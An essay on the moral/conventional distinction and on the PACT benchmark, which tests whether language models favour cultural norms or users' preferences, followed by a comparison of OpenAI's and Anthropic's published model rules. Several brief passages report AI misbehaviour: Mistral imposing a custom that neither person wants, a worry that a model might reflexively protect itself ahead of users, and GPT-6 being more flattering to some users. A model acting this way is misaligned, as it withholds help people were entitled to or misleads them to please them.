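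Psychologists have studied whether ordinary people distinguish morality from custom. Turiel and his colleagues, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* calls social domain theorists, asked children whether different kinds of misbehaviour would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them, or in a place with no rule against them. Children typically answered that hitting someone would still be wrong, but that calling a teacher by her first name would be fine. The researchers concluded that even young children treat harm, rights and justice as moral matters and forms of address as conventional ones.

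The anthropologist Richard Shweder challenged this with research from the 1980s. *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, Stigler and Herdt, 2012 online edition) compares children and adults from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar with families in Hyde Park, Chicago. The offences included a widow eating fish and an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death. Americans would probably call these matters of custom, but many of the Indian participants thought they were wrong everywhere and that no agreement could change this.

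Turiel's side replied that the two groups might share a morality of harm and differ about the facts. People who believe that a widow hurts her dead husband's spirit by eating fish may object to the meal because of that harm. This is a fair point, and the same one that keeps the example of Hume's hosts from supporting relativism. But it could make the theory impossible to refute if researchers can find a belief about harm behind every rule that people take seriously.

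Haidt (1993) and two colleagues therefore used stories about offensive acts that harmed nobody, such as a woman cleaning her toilet with the national flag. They questioned 360 adults and children in the United States and Brazil. Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or taste, while most other participants, especially poorer ones, condemned them as morally wrong. Among those who condemned them, feeling bothered by an act predicted the judgement better than believing it had hurt someone. These results support Shweder, although the class differences within each country are evidence against treating a nation as having one morality.

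Later experiments made the distinction between manners and morals less clear. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that people thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his water before drinking it, even if the host had said it was allowed, so they judged a breach of table manners much as they would a moral offence. Daniel Kelly and others found that judgements about harm can depend on custom. People were more willing to accept an officer whipping a drunken sailor if it happened 300 years ago, when whipping was normal, than if it happened today.

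Quintelier argues that studies supporting the distinction between moral and conventional rules systematically mix up several factors. Hitting a child, for instance, differs in kind from using a teacher's first name, but it is also more serious, so participants' answers may partly reflect seriousness. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, goes further and doubts that moral judgement is a distinct kind of judgement. If he is right, the question of whether a rule is moral may have no sharp answer, though people would still have to decide how much a snub matters.

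Greetings don't fit neatly into Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules. Most people would probably say that a school could abolish "good morning" without wronging anyone, but that a pupil who greets the whole class except one unpopular boy does wrong, even if the teacher allows it.

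## When a norm and a personal preference conflict

A guest at a dinner in an Indian home wants to start eating. The food is hot, but the host is busy with other guests, and the custom is to wait for the host. The guest asks an AI system what to do. A system that follows the community's norms would tell the guest to wait, while one that follows the guest's preference might tell them to begin.

In June 2026, *Whose Norms?* introduced PACT, a large set of test scenes in which a model must choose between a custom and a conflicting personal preference. Other researchers had mostly tested how well models know a community's rules or how well they adapt to one person.

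### Building the scenes

The researchers started with two existing collections of customs. One had 2,633 short scenes of etiquette from 75 countries. The other, based on Wikipedia, had 10,875 statements about different cultures, and they kept the 4,007 that described something a person could choose whether to do.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then generated a personal preference that conflicted with each custom. Each preference had to be one a real person might hold for reasons such as convenience, habit or privacy, and it couldn't mock the custom. Four annotators checked a sample of the scenes and found 96% of the preferences plausible.

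Every scene has one person who must act and another whose country supplies the custom. The researchers varied the age and gender of both, and whether the person acting came from the same country, a nearby one or a distant one. They also used three arrangements of who wants what. At the dinner, these would be:

| Arrangement | What the guest wants | What the host wants | What custom says |
|---|---|---|---|
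| Only the guest would break the custom | To start | The guest to wait | Wait |
| Only the host would break the custom | To wait | The guest to start | Wait |
| Both would break the custom | To start | The guest to start | Wait |

When both diners would rather start eating, a model that still tells them to wait is treating the custom as binding in itself.

### Which models followed the custom

Of the six models in the main test, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B allowed the personal preference most often, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and then OLMo 2 7B. Qwen 3 4B and DeepSeek 7B usually chose the custom, and Mistral 7B almost always did. Most of these models are small, but larger ones showed similar patterns in a further test.

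Most models relaxed the custom more when both people wanted to relax it. Mistral didn't, so it would probably tell the guest to let the food go cold even when neither person cared about the custom.

The reason for the preference mattered too. Models most readily accepted preferences based on taste, style or identity, followed by health, diet or safety, and least readily those based on convenience or habit. The guest who simply wants hot food has one of the weaker cases. This seems reasonable up to a point, since a guest with diabetes who needs to eat now has a better excuse.

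The country in the scene shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. Models allowed more personal preference in Western and Latin American settings, and less in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Some of this may reflect real differences in how strict people are, but it may also reflect a stereotype about which societies value obedience. Models also gave foreigners more leeway than locals, as many hosts probably would.

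The researchers also compared some of the models before and after instruction training, the stage in which a model that only continues text learns to carry out requests. Llama moved strongly towards personal preferences, and Qwen slightly so. DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards norms, Mistral the most. The researchers suggest that training for respectfulness favours norms, while training for helpfulness favours what the user wants. That is plausible, but the companies' training differs in many other ways. A developer could easily shift this balance unintentionally.

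### What 200 people chose

The researchers then presented 63 scenes to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and collected 4,098 valid judgements. Participants were asked what they would do themselves and, separately, what would be socially appropriate.

What people said they would do differed only modestly from what they said was appropriate. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to follow a personal preference than they thought was appropriate, while Americans and South Africans were less willing. The country in the scene predicted people's choices best, and age and gender made no significant difference.

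People agreed with each other least about scenes set in their own country. The researchers point to earlier findings that people see more variety within their own group than in others. An outsider may know only the rule, but someone who has eaten in dozens of Indian homes knows some hosts who would be hurt and others who would say "eat, eat".

This is awkward for anyone who wants a system to follow the community's rules, because the people who know a custom best seem least likely to give a single answer about it. But a norm can exist even when people disagree about it. If 70% of Indians would tell the guest to wait, the guest still runs a real risk by starting.

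GPT-5.4 mini matched the majority's choice most often, but that measure can be misleading. If 55 of 100 people would wait and 45 would start, a model that always answers "wait" matches the majority perfectly, but its answers don't show that nearly half would disagree.

The researchers therefore checked whether the models' answers varied most in the scenes that divided people. The highest correlation was only 0.24, again from GPT-5.4 mini. So the answers of even the best of these models gave little indication of which customs people dispute, which an adviser needs to know before sounding certain.

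Telling the models to answer as a person of a given country, age and gender didn't reliably bring their choices closer to people's. OLMo and Qwen moved closer to the rates at which people chose each option, but DeepSeek's average error rose from 9.2 to 12.8 percentage points. Llama and GPT-5.4 mini, the most permissive models in the main test, also chose the custom more often than people did in this test, so they may be permissive only compared with other models.

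### The option PACT leaves out

PACT's biggest weakness is that it allows only two answers. A real guest could instead ask the host, "Shall we wait for you?"

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the penalty is 1 point if the guest eats cold food, 5 if the guest offends the host, and 0.2 if the guest asks, because asking is slightly awkward. Let p be the probability that the host minds.

- Waiting always costs 1.
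- Starting costs 5p on average.
- Asking costs 0.2 + p on average, because the guest then has to wait only if the host minds.

If the guest can only start or wait, starting is better when p is below 20%, and waiting is better otherwise. If the guest can also ask, asking is best when p is between 5% and 80%. At 30%, for example, the penalty is 1 for waiting, 1.5 for starting and 0.5 for asking. A test that forces a choice between custom and preference can't reward a model for finding the answer that would often serve both people best.

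Asking works less well where people say yes out of politeness. A host who answers "Please, start!" may only be being polite, like the Iranian taxi driver who says "Be my guest" but still expects to be paid.

PACT's preferences also come from a model rather than from people who hold them, and its scenes are in English. It treats each country as having one culture, which the human results suggest is too simple.

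### Four rules for the same dinner

A developer could settle such conflicts with one of four rules. In the table, the guest wants to start in both cases, and only the host's wishes differ.

| Rule | Advice if the host wants the guest to wait | Advice if the host would rather they started |
|---|---|---|
| Let the user decide | Start | Start |
| Protect the other party | Wait | Start |
| Follow the norm unless the user opts out | Wait, unless the guest has rejected the custom | The same |
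| Explain both and leave the choice | "Guests usually wait here, so starting may seem rude. You could ask." | "Guests usually wait here, but your host seems happy for you to start." |

Letting the guest decide respects that the dinner and the reputation are theirs. But a guest who has never heard of the custom hasn't decided to break it. If the system just says "Go ahead", it approves a wish that the guest might have dropped after a one-sentence explanation of the custom.

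The case for letting the user decide is much stronger when the conflict concerns how the system talks to the user. If an Iranian user asks the system to skip the ritual refusals of taarof, the only person who could be offended is the user, who asked for the change.

Protecting the other party fits the idea that people owe each other courtesy, and it is the only one of the four rules under which the guest waits or starts according to what the host wants. But the other party can want too much. In another PACT scene, an American woman visiting a family in Afghanistan is about to go outside with them. Custom calls for a hijab that covers her hair, and she would rather wear a loose scarf. If the system protected whatever her hosts wanted, their wishes would decide what she wears. A better version of the rule would distinguish harm to the hosts, who may get into trouble with the authorities, from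 mere disapproval.

Following the norm unless the user opts out is a sensible default when the system knows little about either person. A guest who waits needlessly eats slightly cooler food, while one who starts too early may lose some of the host's goodwill. But it is hard to say what counts as opting out. A guest who says "I'd like to eat while it's hot" may still want to be polite, whereas one who says "I know they wait here and I don't mind looking rude" has opted out. A system that can't tell these apart will either nag people who have made up their minds or treat every passing wish as a decision to ignore the norm. The default also leads to bad advice if the system has the norm wrong.

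Explaining both sides and letting the user choose avoids many of these problems, as long as the explanation is short, since the user may need it in the middle of a meal. This approach doesn't work when a system acts on its own, for instance when it replies to an invitation while its user is asleep. Someone has to choose a rule for those cases in advance.

For the dinner, it seems best to give a short explanation and suggest that the guest ask the host. The guest learns about the risk in a few seconds, without being told that every host cares. A system that sends messages for its user should probably be more cautious, because the recipient may take a breach of manners as the user's own choice.

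### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three versions, under which the guest would get quite different answers.

**Overton pluralism** means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable at a given time. A single reply can do this by combining the answers, as in "Most guests wait, some families don't mind, and you can ask." This suits the rule of explaining both sides.

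**Steerable pluralism** means that a model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective when someone directs it to. It suits both letting the user decide and following the norm until the user opts out, two rules that differ in where the model starts. But it doesn't settle who should direct the model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* classes both cultural adaptation and personalisation as steerable pluralism, so a model could count as steerable whether it followed India's customs or this guest's wishes.

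**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer about as often as some population does. If 70% of Indians would say "wait", the model gives that answer to about 70% of the guests who ask. This is useful for simulating a survey, and PACT's comparison with human answers tests something close to it. It is an odd way to give advice, because the answer each guest gets would depend on chance, and always giving the more popular answer would suit more guests.

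None of the three versions includes the rule of protecting the other party. A guest could steer a model perfectly and still be rude to a host who never used it, because the versions describe whose views a model's answers represent, while the host's claim is about what happens to the host.

Overton pluralism seems to fit advice about manners best, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Always including the answer "just start" may make a serious breach sound like a matter of taste, while leaving it out may hide a choice that many locals would make.

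Sorensen and colleagues note that ordinary training on people's choices may already push models towards showing a range of views, if that is what people prefer, but say that this needs more study. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system, collected answers from several models, each representing a community, and used another model to merge them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give the range of views directly. This would reduce the computation needed, but a list of views is useful to the guest only if it shows which of them the host is likely to hold.

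### What the companies' rules say

In practice, the companies that build AI systems choose the default. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic publishes a constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models.

OpenAI gives each of its policies, and each instruction the model receives, a level of authority. *Our approach to the model spec* explains that a model should refuse to help make a bomb whatever the user says. The model should also avoid abuse by default, but should generally agree to "roast" a user who asks for insults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes two kinds of changeable default. Users can override some principles only explicitly, while hints in the conversation can override weaker guidelines.

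At dinner, for example, a guest's wish for hot food might be enough to override a weak guideline about manners, but a stronger default would apply until the guest rejected the custom outright.

OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to individual preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI also dropped or played down principles such as kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which he doesn't regard as matters of style.

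The same update also gives more weight to the community. The model should now follow relevant social norms by default, and it should consider the circumstances of the people its actions affect, who could include the host. It still has to work out whose norms are relevant when the guest and the host come from different countries.

OpenAI's approach to such conflicts is closest to explaining the norm and leaving the choice to the user. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond to facts they have overlooked. For example, the model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. By this reasoning, the model should tell the guest about the custom and then let the guest start.

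OpenAI treats preferences about opinions differently from preferences about style. Users can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it. Roughly the same distinction between form and substance applies to Paulo's café budget.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith rely less on rules. They accept that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but argue that rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw. They fear that a model that learns always to recommend professional help when people discuss their feelings may generalise from this and put protecting itself ahead of the person it is talking to. They would keep strict rules mainly for cases where mistakes are very serious or people might try to manipulate the model, and table manners seldom involve either.

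They also want Claude to speak frankly, and they distinguish helpfulness from "pleasing the user". Claude should care about people's deeper interests and intentions while treating them as adults who can decide what is good for them. If the guest's deeper interest is a pleasant evening with the host, Claude should at least mention the custom. Their most relevant remark on cultural difference is probably that good values don't mean a fixed set of correct ones. This leaves room for different customs, but it isn't enough to predict exactly what Claude would tell the guest.

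The two companies' models may well give the guest similar advice, but they differ more in what an outsider can check. With OpenAI's levels of authority, a critic can check whether a model deferred at the right point, while a critic of Claude has to argue about whether it showed good judgement. But Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. A better example would be a guest with a mild preference and a host whose preference is unknown.

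Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Some defaults also vary for reasons that have little to do with principle. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, on the day OpenAI published the new Spec, it also made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans. It left the main GPT-6 model on more expensive plans unchanged, so for a time at least, how much ChatGPT flattered someone depended partly on what they paid.

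### Whether the public should help set the default

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have little independent guidance on writing model specs. The people affected by these specs could be one source of guidance.

The main argument for asking them is that a default affects many people who never chose it. Most users never change their settings, and the host at the dinner can't. A company's staff may also not notice that a default is a choice, just as English speakers may not notice that a short, friendly greeting can imply a rank. Hiring one expert per country wouldn't solve the problem, because people disagree most about their own country's customs.

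Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance in the new Spec. The answers could reveal mistakes, but this is a weak form of public input because the respondents will mostly be people who read documents like the Spec, and the company decides what to do with their answers.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The organisers favoured proposals with support across groups of voters who otherwise disagreed. About half of the ideas in the resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's rules proved usable. A model trained on them showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's rules, and did about as well at language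 and maths.

Looking for support across groups protects minorities from a simple majority vote. But sceptics can point out that this method tends to leave out the questions that divide people, which are the ones where it is most needed. Voters might all agree that a chatbot should "respect other cultures" and still split over whether the guest should wait. A plain vote would settle the question, but it would bring back the averaging problem, in which the larger country's manners become everyone's default.

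Another objection is that the wrong people may be voting. Americans have no special claim to decide how guests behave in Indian homes, and Indian voters may disagree among themselves. Even a perfectly representative Indian vote would not show what this particular host prefers.

These objections are stronger against letting the public choose the manners than against letting it choose the rule for resolving conflicts. A panel of hosts and guests from several countries could consider whether a system should mention a custom the user doesn't know about, and how clearly a user has to reject it. The panel could discuss real cases and include asking the host as an option. If its members also said what they would do and what they thought appropriate, as PACT's participants did, a developer would learn which customs people dispute. The system could then state the settled customs plainly and tell the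 guest when locals disagree.
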